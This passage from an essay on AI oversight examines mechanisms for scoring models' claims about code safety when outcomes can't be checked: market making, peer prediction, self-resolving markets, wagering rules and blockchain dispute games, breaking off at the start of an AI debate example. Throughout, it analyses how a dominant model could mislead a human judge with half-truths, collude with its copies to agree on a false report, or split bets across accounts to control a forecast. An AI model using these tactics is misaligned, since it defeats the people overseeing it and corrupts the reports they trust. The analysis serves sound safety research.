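Some questions about an AI's work can't be settled by waiting to see what happens. The payment code might contain a backdoor that stays dormant for ten years, or the company might want to know whether the code treats customers fairly, which no incident report will settle. The company can still pay for answers by settling bets according to what a person ends up believing or what other models report. In either case, a participant that can influence that person or those models can influence its own pay.

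### Betting on what a person will finally believe

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed training a model by market making. One model, the predictor, estimates the chance that a person will answer yes to a question after hearing the arguments. Another model, the arguer, tries to change that estimate. Training on a yes-or-no question goes as follows:

1. The predictor states pₜ, its probability that the person will finally say yes.
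2. The arguer adds an argument to the question.
3. The predictor reads the argument and states a new probability, pₜ₊₁.
4. The arguer earns |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|, the size of the change in either direction.
5. Once the predictions stop moving, the person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*. Each prediction then costs the predictor a penalty of −p* ln pₜ − (1 − p*) ln(1 − pₜ).

The penalty is smallest when pₜ equals p*, so the predictor learns to give the answer at the start that the person would reach at the end. The company then keeps the predictor and discards the arguer.

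Suppose the question is whether the payment code is unsafe, and the predictor starts at 30 percent. The arguer points out that the refund function skips a permission check, and the prediction rises to 85 percent. The arguer adds that the login module makes the same check, and the prediction falls to 20 percent. It then shows that the mobile app bypasses the login module, and the prediction rises to 90 percent. No further argument changes the prediction, and the engineer who reads the exchange also settles on 90 percent. The penalty for the opening prediction of 30 percent is 1.12, whereas an opening prediction of 90 percent would have had a penalty of 0.33.

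Hubinger compares the arguer to a trader who can change the event after betting on it, as the saboteur did by planting a flaw. Here the event is a person's opinion, and the trader's job is to change it. When the price stops moving, the trader has no argument left that would change the person's mind.

This works only if the arguer is myopic, meaning that it maximizes its reward for the current step and ignores later ones. A myopic arguer that knew all three facts would present them together, because that moves the prediction by 0.60 in one step instead of 0.55. An arguer that planned ahead would prefer the three separate steps, which earn 1.90 in total, and would use half-truths to move the engineer's prediction back and forth for as long as possible.

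### Why the predictor might become truthful

Hubinger's argument for truthful convergence is clearest for a simple task. Suppose a person who can add only two numbers at a time must sum a long list that both models can see. The person accepts only two kinds of argument. For a list with one number, the arguer may say that the sum is that number. For a longer list, it may quote the predictor's answers for the two halves and add them.

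If the predictor gives 25 as the total of the list 4, 7, 1, 9, but gives 11 for 4 and 7 and 10 for 1 and 9, the arguer can cite the 11 and the 10. The person checks that these add up to 21, and the predictor is penalized for its mistake. The same reasoning works for lists of any length. The predictor must get single numbers right, which forces it to get pairs right, then lists of four, and so on. Its answers are all correct once no argument can change any of them.

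A critic objected that market making would need much longer arguments than debate. If the person had to check every step, summing a list of 1,024 numbers would take 1,023 additions, while two debaters could settle a dispute about the sum in ten rounds by repeatedly halving the part of the list they disagree about. Letting the arguer quote the predictor removes this disadvantage, but the person then has to trust answers they can't check.

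That trust is safe only if every question breaks down into smaller ones. In the discussion of the proposal, critics pointed out that the answers to real questions may instead depend on each other. The predictor might call the refund function safe because the login module checks permissions, and the login module safe because the refund function checks them. Both answers may be wrong. Hubinger thinks a person could in theory always insist on smaller questions, but his critic doubts that anyone could do so in practice. Outside arithmetic, it is often unclear which of two questions is smaller.

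Small errors also accumulate. If each addition has a 0.1 percent chance of error, the sum of 1,024 numbers is correct only about 36 percent of the time, so training may reward a wrong answer.

Another objection is that the arguer gets no reward if the predictor is truthful. Suppose the question is how many of 100 coins landed heads, and the person counts each unseen coin as half a head. If the arguer always reveals every coin, the predictor can give the right number from the start, and the arguer's reward is zero. If the arguer stays silent at random, the predictor can't predict which coins the person will see, so each revealed coin still changes the prediction. Hubinger replied that a properly myopic arguer would ignore how its past behaviour had shaped the predictor. The critic doubted that ordinary training would produce such an arguer.

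### When the final belief is stable and false

Even if training converges perfectly, the predictor learns what a person would believe, which may be false. One commenter imagined a predictor that tells the person to run out of the room. The person leaves and never reads what the arguer writes next, so the prediction is stable.

An arguer could claim that it picked two of a hundred numbers at random and got 20 and 30, so the total must be about 2,500. If it actually chose two of the largest numbers, the total might be 1,000. Another argument could expose the trick, but only if the person judging has the time and skill to follow it. Hubinger concedes that people may find some false arguments more convincing than any correct one, even after hearing every reply.

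Some beliefs also take too long to settle. A commenter asked how the predictor would handle a question as hard as "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" was for an educated person in 1690. People have argued about that question for centuries without reaching a stable answer. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns whatever the person happens to think at that point.

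The same model argues both sides here, so every lie gets a reply from an equally capable author with the same incentive to change the person's mind. A very strong arguer therefore lacks the advantage that a strong debater has over a weak opponent. The danger comes from the gap in ability between the arguer and the person. As long as the person can recognize a good objection once it is stated, a stronger arguer helps, because it finds more good objections. If it can also find falsehoods whose refutations the person can't understand, extra strength makes the person's final belief worse, and the predictor still earns a perfect score for forecasting that mistaken belief.

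Hubinger's partial remedy is to attach to each argument a copy of the model that wrote it. The next arguer can question this copy, look for contradictions, and earn a reward for exposing a deliberate lie. But this can't expose a mistake that every copy shares.

### A small test with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version without a human or any training. A language model gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability. A second copy of the same model argued for whatever would change the probability most, and the first copy answered again. This continued for up to ten answers, or until the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of each other. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the final answers were than the first ones, averaged over the models in each family:

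| Model family | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | General knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | Moral intuition (ETHICS) | Fairness (ETHICS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Medium-sized models gained the most. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved by 14 points on average, the 235-billion-parameter one by 6.5, and the smallest hardly at all. Both open-weight GPT models became less accurate on four of the five tests. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8 percent higher than with debate.

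These gains are little evidence of how the method would work with a dominant participant, because equally strong copies always played the two roles and the experiment assumed that both took part in good faith. The baseline is the model's first answer, so some of the improvement may come from thinking for longer. The stopping rule is also loose, since probabilities of 42, 50 and 60 percent count as settled even though they point to different answers.

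### Paying only for arguments that survive correction

Hubinger's arguer earns as much for a misleading argument as for a correction of the same size. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, propose paying for each contribution according to how useful it looks once the person has heard everything. Their version covers decisions, such as which of several repairs to make, as well as forecasts.

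In their example, a probability rises from 10 to 40 percent after one fact is revealed and falls to 20 percent after another. For the payment code, the first fact might be that the refund function skips a permission check, and the second that the login module catches most such cases. Suppose the company pays 1,000 dollars times the improvement in the logarithmic score, judged by its beliefs at the time of payment. If it pays immediately, a model that reveals only the missing check earns 311 dollars, while one that honestly reveals both facts earns 44 because its report is less alarming.

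Under the new rule, copies of one model speak in turn, and the company notes what it would have decided after each contribution. When no copy has anything to add, the company uses its final belief to estimate how much each contribution improved the decision. If one copy mentions only the missing check, the company's belief rises from 10 to 40 percent. If another copy then mentions the login module, the belief falls to its final value of 20 percent. Judged by that final belief, the first copy made the decision worse and loses 47 dollars, while the second improved it and earns 92. The first copy would have earned 44 dollars by stating both facts.

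The company can't set the number of copies in advance, because a fixed group could collude to share a larger total reward. The possibility that another copy will expose the collusion is meant to prevent this.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium the first copy makes whichever statement looks most valuable to the person among those that no later copy can profitably challenge, and the rest stay silent. The best statement may not be among them. Suppose a true warning about the code would improve the company's decision by 1 unit, a low-cost reply makes the warning look wrong, and refuting that reply costs 100 units. No copy will spend 100 units to defend the warning, so no copy will give it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the company's loss can never exceed the cost of defending the truth, but they haven't proved it. Even that guarantee would be weak if the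 supplier's model could write code whose flaws are very costly to explain.

They also design a market in which a buyer's language model reads information before deciding whether to pay for it, and can buy further information to help it judge the offers. The model forgets anything it doesn't buy. They prove that a buyer who hasn't yet seen the offers expects to do at least as well this way as under any other scheme in which decisions can use only purchased information. But they assume a perfectly rational buyer who knows how likely a seller is to make each claim in each situation, and a weak judge facing a much stronger seller doesn't know this.

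### Scoring reports against each other

Peer prediction removes the human judge and pays each model according to what other models report. The simplest version pays two models a dollar each whenever their answers match. Both can then get paid every time by always answering "pass" without opening the code.

A better version treats each report as a forecast of the other. Suppose the payment code is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and two models each run a different test. Sound code passes both tests, while flawed code fails exactly one, which is equally likely to be either. The chance that the other model's test passed is therefore two thirds if a model's own test passed, and 1 if it failed.

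Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, use these same probabilities in an example. Their payment is one minus a Brier penalty, summed over both possible reports:

| Model's report | Payment if the other reports a pass | Payment if the other reports a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Failure | 1 | −1 |

If the other model is honest, a model whose test passed earns an average of 5/9 if it says so and 1/3 if it lies. A model whose test failed earns an average of 1 if it is honest and 7/9 if it lies. Honesty earns 2/9 more in both cases, even though the company never learns whether the code is sound.

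If a model could earn a million dollars elsewhere by hiding a failed test, the company would have to multiply these payments by more than 4.5 million. Bergemann and colleagues point out that larger rewards need not cost money, because a reward in AI training is only a number. But their method requires models with different private information to expect different reports from their peers, and the company must know those expectations in advance.

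There is also a dishonest equilibrium in which one model always reports a failure and the other always reports a pass, without either running its test, so the company learns nothing. The model reporting failures earns 1 every time and the other earns 1/9, and each would earn less if it alone changed its report. People don't always find the honest equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes an experiment in which online workers answered truthfully more often for a fixed fee than for peer-prediction payments.

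### Using a weak model to score stronger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to long written answers. A small language model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant is to give its answer, then estimates this again after reading another participant's answer. The second participant earns

ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer).

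If reading the second answer raises the expert's probability from 1 percent to 4 percent, its author earns ln 4, or about 1.39. If reading it lowers the probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, its author loses about 0.69. Every participant takes both roles with every other participant.

When all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues extend a weaker form of this guarantee to models with different starting beliefs, provided there are enough participants and experts and all come from the same population. A dominant model that differs greatly from the others would not fit the same-population condition well.

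In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

Peer scores also became better at separating honest from deceptive participants as the participants grew larger relative to the expert. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer scoring still worked at size differences of more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and relies more on what it reads, so an honest answer improves its predictions a lot and a deceptive one harms them more.

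The advantage over direct judging disappears when a larger judge is available. In a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the scores had these correlations with whether answers were correct:

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer scoring | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct judging | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

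The best direct judge beat the best peer-scoring expert, so peer scoring is mainly useful to a company that has no capable judge it can trust. A size gap doesn't guarantee success. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert scored the honest answer higher only 44 percent of the time when the participants were 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert did so 81 percent of the time when the participants were smaller. Peer scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics and physics, hardly at all in the humanities, and negatively in general knowledge.

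### One operator behind most of the reports

Peer prediction protects against a participant that lies alone, but not against participants that lie together. In the example with two tests, an operator who controls both models can have them always report a pass and collect a total of 14/9 per question, while honest reports would earn the two models a total of 4/3 on average.

Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four participants with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but deceivers scored better when they made up half the group or more. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models still scored better when there were two deceivers, but results were mixed with three. The deceivers were copies of one model with the same instruction to deceive, and had no joint plan. A dominant AI that agreed on one false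 account with its copies would be harder to catch, because each copy's report would predict the others very well.

*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) derives the maximum size of colluding group that truthful reporting can withstand. This maximum is lower if the group judges its plan before seeing any evidence, which copies of one model could easily do.

*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) instead finds a gradual decline in protection for a network of sensors scored against one another. Any group that adds the same error to its readings is penalized unless it controls every sensor, but the penalty shrinks as the group grows. A supplier with a million dollars at stake might gladly accept a small penalty. The paper proposes verifying identities so that nobody can pose as the whole network. With AI models, the company would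 also have to check that differently named participants aren't running the same underlying model.

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) describes payments that keep an operator honest even when it controls all but one of the reports. To calculate these payments, the company needs to know how likely each result is for each kind of code, and it may not know this for flaws that only the strongest model understands.

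### Markets that settle on their own last report

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) turns peer prediction into a market. Traders report probabilities one at a time, each seeing all the earlier reports, and the market has a small chance of ending after each report. The company then treats the final report as the truth and pays earlier traders for how much they moved the forecast towards it. The last k traders get a flat fee instead, because they are close enough to the end to sway the final report.

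A case with two traders shows the danger of settling a bet too soon. The first trader has evidence that puts the chance of an event at 49 percent, but could pretend to have evidence that puts it at 99 percent. The second knows almost nothing and believes whatever it sees. If the company scores the first trader against the second trader's report, the first gets about −0.69 for being honest and about −0.06 for lying, because the lie makes both traders agree on a confident answer.

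Further independent evidence reduces the gain from lying. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a false report can shift the liar's expectation of the final forecast by at most

¼ [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] (1 − δ)ᵏ.

Here η is the lowest probability of any test result, whether the code is sound or flawed, and δ measures how informative the weakest test is. To keep the shift below one percentage point, k must be 21 if every trader's test is right 80 percent of the time, and 149 if every test is right 60 percent of the time. If one dominant model has a test that is right 99.9 percent of the time and the others' tests are right 60 percent of the time, k must be 497. Each of these later reports must also add independent evidence, which reports from copies of the same weak model would not.

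If all traders repeat the same number, everyone after the first earns nothing, so traders are less tempted by this uninformative equilibrium than in simpler schemes. Paying each trader based on the report made a fixed, even number of steps later would be much worse, because traders could alternate between 0 and 100 percent and, in theory, earn unlimited amounts. Settling every bet on one final report prevents this, but it doesn't stop an operator that submits nine tenths of the reports, since the final one will probably be its own.

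Srinivasan and colleagues offer no experiments. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes markets on scientific replications. The organizers settled these markets at their final prices because the replications were taking too long. The markets predicted 75 percent of the results correctly, but the traders had expected the replications to settle their bets, so this accuracy is not evidence that self-resolving markets work. The survey calls a market that settles on its own price a bubble without fundamental value.

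A company with some trusted models could place them at the end of the market. Srinivasan and colleagues note that this restores the incentive to be honest if there are at least k trusted models. For the payment code, these models would have to run their own tests, because a trusted model that only repeats the market price would let the dominant trader control the settlement.

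## Rules that limit the power of a large bankroll

In most of the failures so far, traders used money to influence a price. The obvious remedy is to prevent this, but traders who were right in the past tend to have more money, which is a good reason to let money affect prices.

### How a market learns by moving money

A trader who follows the Kelly rule bets the share of its wealth that makes its wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the trader believes an event has probability p, and p is higher than the market price m, it bets (p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth on the event. At a price of 50 cents, a trader who believes the probability is 90 percent bets 80 percent of its wealth. If p is lower than m, the trader bets (m − p)/m of its wealth against the event.

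Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out what happens when everyone bets like this. The two sides of the market balance only at the price

m = Σ wᵢpᵢ,

where wᵢ is trader i's share of all the money. The price is therefore the average belief weighted by wealth. When the bets settle, trader i's share becomes wᵢpᵢ/m if the event happened and wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m) if it didn't.

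In this market, each trader's share of the money changes according to Bayes' theorem, as if the share were the probability that the trader's beliefs are right. The market's forecast therefore adjusts to the evidence even if no trader changes its beliefs. In one simulation, 100 traders with fixed beliefs bet repeatedly on the same kind of event. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, most of the money belonged to traders who put its probability near two thirds.

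Beygelzimer and colleagues also limit how badly such a market can do. The log loss on a question is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. If L is the market's total log loss over many questions and Lᵢ is trader i's, then for every trader

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ),

where wᵢ is now the trader's share at the start. The proof is short. Multiplying together all the changes in trader i's share gives a final share of wᵢe^(L − Lᵢ), and nobody can own more than all the money.

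Suppose honest traders start with 0.1 percent of the money. On each of a series of questions they put the chance of an event at 90 percent, which is correct, while the dominant trader puts it at 50. The first price is 50.04 percent, so the honest traders hardly affect it. But each time the event happens, their wealth relative to the dominant trader's grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each time it doesn't, it shrinks to a fifth. The logarithm of this ratio rises on average by

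0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368

per question. It has to rise by ln 999, or 6.91, for the two sides to be equally rich, which takes about 19 questions. The price is then 70 percent, and after another 19 it is almost exactly 90. However long the series runs, the market's total log loss never exceeds the honest traders' by more than ln 1,000, which is also about 6.91.

### One decisive question

If nineteen questions run one after another and each takes ninety days to settle, the honest traders need nearly five years to catch up.

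On a single question, the bound gives almost no protection. Suppose the honest traders, who still have 0.1 percent of the money, think the payment code has a 90 percent chance of a serious flaw, and the dominant trader bets as if the chance were zero. The price is 0.09 percent, so the company deploys the code. When the flaw appears, the dominant trader loses everything and the honest traders own the whole market. The market's log loss on this question exceeds the honest traders' by exactly ln 1,000, so the bound holds. The bound weights every question equally, no matter how much more the company cares about this one.

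A dominant trader can also avoid losing influence beforehand by forecasting as well as everyone else. If two sides always make the same forecasts, their shares of the money never change. If the dominant trader forecasts slightly better, its share grows. For example, suppose a model and a group of rivals start with equal wealth and bet on events that each have a 90 percent chance of happening. If the model forecasts 90 percent and its rivals forecast 80 percent, the rivals will typically have less than 0.1 percent of the money after 200 questions. If the model then puts the risk in the payment code at 2 percent, the price will be about 2 percent even if all its rivals put it at 60 percent. A long record of accuracy therefore gives the model the power to mislead the company on one important question.

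The theorem also assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which a dominant trader has no reason to do. Many gamblers bet only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as mixing one's own belief with the market price. Such caution further reduces honest traders' influence, just as herding reduced traders' influence in Smart and colleagues' model.

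### Do richer traders know more?

Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, gives another reason to let richer traders have more influence. A trader who can bet more has more to gain from research, so richer traders should be better informed.

Traders with more money have more reason to pay for information. For example, a contract on the payment code trades at 50 cents, and a trader with no opinion about it can buy a test that is right 80 percent of the time for 500 dollars. If the trader doesn't mind risk and bets everything on the result, its expected profit is 60 percent of its money, so the test is worth buying for anyone with more than about 833 dollars. A test that is right 90 percent of the time raises the expected profit to 80 percent. If it costs 5,000 dollars more than the first test, it is the better choice only for traders with over 25,000 dollars.

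Research also appeals most to traders whose opinion is close to the price. Someone who is 95 percent sure of a flaw would still be 83 percent sure after the 80 percent test found nothing, and would buy anyway, so they have no reason to pay for the test. In a numerical example, Siemroth finds that prices are on average ten percentage points closer to the truth when traders can do research than when they can't.

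Siemroth concludes that institutions should give more weight to people with larger stakes, unless those people start out with less accurate opinions. This exception matters for AI oversight because the supplier's bankroll comes from selling code and is therefore no sign of good forecasting. Siemroth also assumes that no trader can move the price and that nobody has an outside stake, and neither assumption holds for the supplier.

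### Caps and larger subsidies

A position cap limits how much each account can bet. Suppose twenty honest models and the supplier's model can each bet up to $5,000. The honest models estimate a 60 percent chance of a flaw, and the supplier's model estimates 5 percent. If they all bet by the Kelly rule, the price is about 57 percent, however rich the supplier is.

The supplier can evade the cap by opening more accounts. With 100 accounts, its model holds five sixths of the money in the market, and the price falls to 14 percent. Splitting a bet across accounts doesn't change its total cost under the logarithmic market scoring rule, so the supplier could have made its earlier purchase for 13,863 dollars through fourteen accounts capped at 1,000 dollars each.

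Limits gentler than a cap also reward traders for splitting their money across accounts. If influence grew with the square root of money, an account with 10,000 dollars would have a weight of 100, but splitting that money equally among a hundred accounts would give them a combined weight of 1,000. The same problem arises under any rule that gives a trader less than twice the influence for twice the money. A cap works only if the company knows who is behind each account.

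A cap is easier to enforce in a private market of AI models than on a public exchange. The company can choose the participants and give each one the same budget, so the supplier's wealth no longer matters directly. As with peer prediction, the company still has to check for copies of one model under different names and make sure the supplier isn't paying the other participants. Like Huang and Shoham's stopping rule, a cap also restrains an honest model that has found a fatal flaw.

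A larger subsidy works without identifying traders, but it is expensive. To make a false move from 20 to 80 percent cost the supplier more than the million-dollar fee it stands to gain, the company has to set b at about 1.2 million dollars. The company then risks losing about 833,000 dollars itself, nearly as much as the fee.

### Wagers that don't affect honesty

In a wagering mechanism, each participant submits one forecast and one wager, and never trades. An older version, the weighted-score mechanism, pays each participant its wager times the difference between its score and the wager-weighted average score. These payments add up to zero, so the company doesn't have to provide a subsidy. But a participant should wager as much as it can if it expects to beat the average, and nothing otherwise, so the size of a wager is little evidence of how much the participant knows.

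Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed a replacement for language models, called WALLA. It pays

w(s − b − cw),

where w is the participant's wager, s is its score under a proper scoring rule, and b is a baseline calculated only from the other participants' forecasts and wagers. The constant c sets a charge that grows with the square of the wager.

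They prove that honesty is a dominant strategy whatever the wager. The participant's forecast affects only s, so the incentive is the same as for a lone forecaster under a proper scoring rule. They also prove that the best wager is A/(2c) if the participant expects to beat the baseline by A, and zero if it doesn't expect to beat it. The company's total loss can't exceed R²/(4c), where R is the range of possible scores, however many participants there are.

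For example, suppose the score is one minus the Brier penalty and c is 0.5. A model that believes the payment code has an 80 percent chance of a flaw, and expects the others to say 50 percent, expects to beat them by 0.3² = 0.09, so it wagers 0.09. If one unit of payment is 10,000 dollars, the company can lose at most 5,000 dollars.

Luo and colleagues tested this with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They left each model's forecasts unchanged and trained a small network to choose wagers from the model's internal state, using only that model's own payments. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that the combined forecast got right:

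| Method | Medical exams (MedMCQA) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Science (ARC-Challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 76.5 | 85.2 | 87.4 |
| Best single model | 79.8 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| WALLA | 81.2 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| Weights trained with access to every model's internal state | 82.7 | 87.1 | 90.4 |

The mechanism did best when one participant had information that the others lacked. In another test, four copies of a medical model answered research questions, and one randomly chosen copy saw the relevant abstract each time. A simple average of the four was right 71.7 percent of the time, while WALLA was right 87.0 percent, almost as often as a copy that always had the abstract. The copies had learned to wager heavily when they had seen the abstract and close to nothing when they hadn't.

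No participant in these experiments had an outside stake, and all the models were of similar size. If one model were better at everything, the rest would learn to bet nothing, and the combined forecast would be that model's forecast alone. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this but expect model updates and changing questions to keep several models involved.

### What a very large wager still does

WALLA averages the forecasts, weighting each by its wager, so a wager a hundred times as large as all the others combined gets 99 percent of the weight. The honesty theorem covers only participants that care solely about their payment, so it does not cover the supplier, which cares about the forecast.

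Suppose a single honest model forecasts 80 percent and the supplier's model falsely reports zero. Even if the honest model foresees the lie, its best wager is only 0.64, and the supplier's model can bring the combined forecast down to 20 percent by wagering 1.92. This costs the supplier about 30,700 dollars on average, which is more than a similar lie costs under the logarithmic scoring rule with a similar subsidy, but little compared with a million-dollar fee. If the honest model doesn't foresee the lie and wagers 0.09, the same result costs the supplier about 2,100 dollars.

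The company could refuse any wager above 1. With these scores, no honest participant would want to wager more, so the cap would not harm them. The supplier's model could then lower the forecast only to 31 percent using one account, but it could still reach 20 percent using two.

Splitting a wager among many accounts also avoids most of the charge on large wagers, because that charge grows with the square of each wager. To take 99 percent of the weight with one account, the supplier's model would have to wager 64 and lose about 21 million dollars on average. With a thousand accounts, it would lose about 25,000 dollars, because the charge nearly disappears and each account's baseline consists almost entirely of the other accounts' equally bad scores. WALLA keeps wagers from distorting the forecasts of models that only maximize their own payment, but the company still has to know who controls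 each account.

### Deposits and disputes on blockchains

Some blockchain systems let anyone take part, under any number of names, without giving more weight to the claims of richer participants. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum, the blockchain that holds its users' funds, and reports the results back. Repeating all the work on Ethereum would be impractical, so anyone can post a result with a deposit, and others have about a week to post a different result with their own deposit. The two sides then repeatedly halve the stretch of computation they disagree about, until one step is left that Ethereum can check directly. The loser forfeits its deposit.

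An honest party wins every such dispute it takes part in, however rich its opponent is. But taking part requires deposits, transaction fees and computing power, so an attacker can post a thousand false results under different names and try to outlast the honest party. As *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) explains, the attacker can delay the outcome almost indefinitely if the disputes run one after another, but the honest party may run out of money if they all run at once.

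Arbitrum's first system let each party fight only one dispute at a time. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) explains how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker uses one account to back a false result and its other accounts to back the true one. The other accounts then lose to the first on purpose, as slowly as they can, before it has to face anyone honest. N accounts can delay the outcome by about 2N challenge periods, where a challenge period is the time each side has for all its moves. With one-week periods, ten accounts could cause a delay of about twenty weeks. Arbitrum therefore let only approved parties take part.

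Newer systems prevent parties from losing on purpose by making each one commit at the start to every step of the computation. Ethereum rejects any later move that doesn't match those steps, so nobody can defend the true result badly. Honest parties can also continue each other's disputes without trusting one another, and they need only one deposit between them for the main claim.

In a refereed tournament, the results are paired off in knockout rounds. The true result meets one opponent per round, so the honest side fights about log₂(1 + N) disputes against N false results, or ten if there are a thousand. This limits the honest side's work, but it is slow. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false results could hold up a tournament for five weeks. Long computations need several levels of disputes, from coarse to fine. With three levels, an attacker could use fewer than 80 deposits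 to cause a 27-week delay.

### What BoLD guarantees, and at what price

BoLD, which Arbitrum launched on its main network in February 2025, makes all the results compete at once. Alvarez and colleagues prove that a dispute ends within

2(C + D),

however many false results there are. C is the longest total time for which an attacker can keep the honest side's messages off Ethereum, which they put at about a week, and D is the few hours that the moves themselves take.

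The honest side's costs do depend on the number of false results, N. In the simplest version, with a computation of 2ᵏ steps, its extra fees are at most

N[k·g₁ + g₂ + (k + 1)·g₃],

where g₁ is the fee for halving a disputed stretch, g₂ the fee for proving the last step, and g₃ the fee for updating a clock. The attacker has to put down a deposit for each false result and will lose it, so raising the deposit makes attacking more expensive relative to defending.

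Arbitrum uses three levels of disputes, which makes it harder to give the honest side a large cost advantage over an attacker. An attacker's deposits at one level can force the honest side to make just as many at the next level down. To make the attacker pay ρ times as much as the honest side, each deposit must be about ρ times the one below it, so the top deposit grows with ρ³. Arbitrum recommended deposits of 3,600, 555 and 79 ether (Ethereum's currency) and calculated that an attacker would then have to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend. A ratio of 1,000 would have required a deposit of a million ether, worth $2.56 billion at the time.

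A rich enough attacker can still win. Nehab and colleagues, who designed a rival system, point out that an attacker with about 6.5 times the honest side's funds could exhaust those funds. The honest side would need about $155 million to stop a $1 billion attack. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that a successful attacker could steal about $10 billion, so a $1 billion attack might be worth trying.

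Raising money for these deposits should be easier than raising it for bets in a prediction market. Honest parties get their deposits back, and Arbitrum provides a contract through which strangers can pool them. Potential contributors can also rerun the computation to see which side is right, a check that the lenders in Shleifer and Vishny's model did not have.

Another option is to raise the deposit with each rival result. If the first deposit is S, the second 2S and so on, an attacker pays 5,050S to post 100 false results, while an honest party that posts last pays 101S. Alvarez and colleagues think this is practical with one or two levels of disputes. With three levels, the attacker's disadvantage grows only with the fourth root of the number of false results.

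*Dave* comes closer to making wealth irrelevant. It puts the results into small groups in each round, so the true result usually faces one, three or seven opponents. It eliminates a result only after more losses than blocked messages could explain. The honest side's costs and the delay grow with the logarithm of what the attacker spends, and Nehab and colleagues expect any realistic dispute to end within two to five challenge periods. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) gets a similar effect by paying the winner of each dispute before the next round starts. The honest party can use its winnings to fight twice as many disputes each round, so it could defeat 1,000 challengers in about ten rounds without adding to its deposit.

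All of these systems depend on the honest side's messages reaching the blockchain, and a rich attacker could try to buy up the block space those messages need. In a BoLD dispute, the honest side has to post at most about 60 transactions, and a one-week period contains about 50,000 blocks, so the attacker would have to keep outbidding the honest side for most of the week. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* also describes a two-day period in which a Security Council can intervene as a last resort.

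Checking results also brings little reward when nobody cheats. Arbitrum cites research which found that parties check only some of the time unless they are paid to check. Traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model face the same problem.

A deposit-backed dispute could settle a claim that the payment code passed ten million automated tests. A single honest model could expose a false result by rerunning the tests, even if the supplier were much richer. The code's safety is harder to settle this way, because no agreed series of steps leads from the code to an answer. The honest model must also be able to repeat the whole computation, which it can't do if the supplier's model has vastly more computing power.

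## Why an honest debater can lose to a stronger one

AI debate shares its main idea with Arbitrum's method of halving a disputed computation until one step is left. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei designed the debate game at OpenAI in 2018, based on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting. Their mathematical case assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, an honest debater can lose even to an equally capable opponent.

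### Following one line of argument

Before the debaters start taking turns, each answers the question, and both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, even if the opponent has made fifty.

A full case for deploying payment code might contain a million claims. At each step, the critic objects to the claim it thinks is wrong, so the debate follows a single path through them and stays short. If the critic plays perfectly and still loses, the judge can trust the claims that nobody discussed.

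OpenAI illustrates this by counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, says that there are 19 primes between 1 and 64. Bob, the critic, knows that there are 18. The judge can add, and can check whether one small number is prime, but has no time to check all 64. Alice must divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left:

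| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
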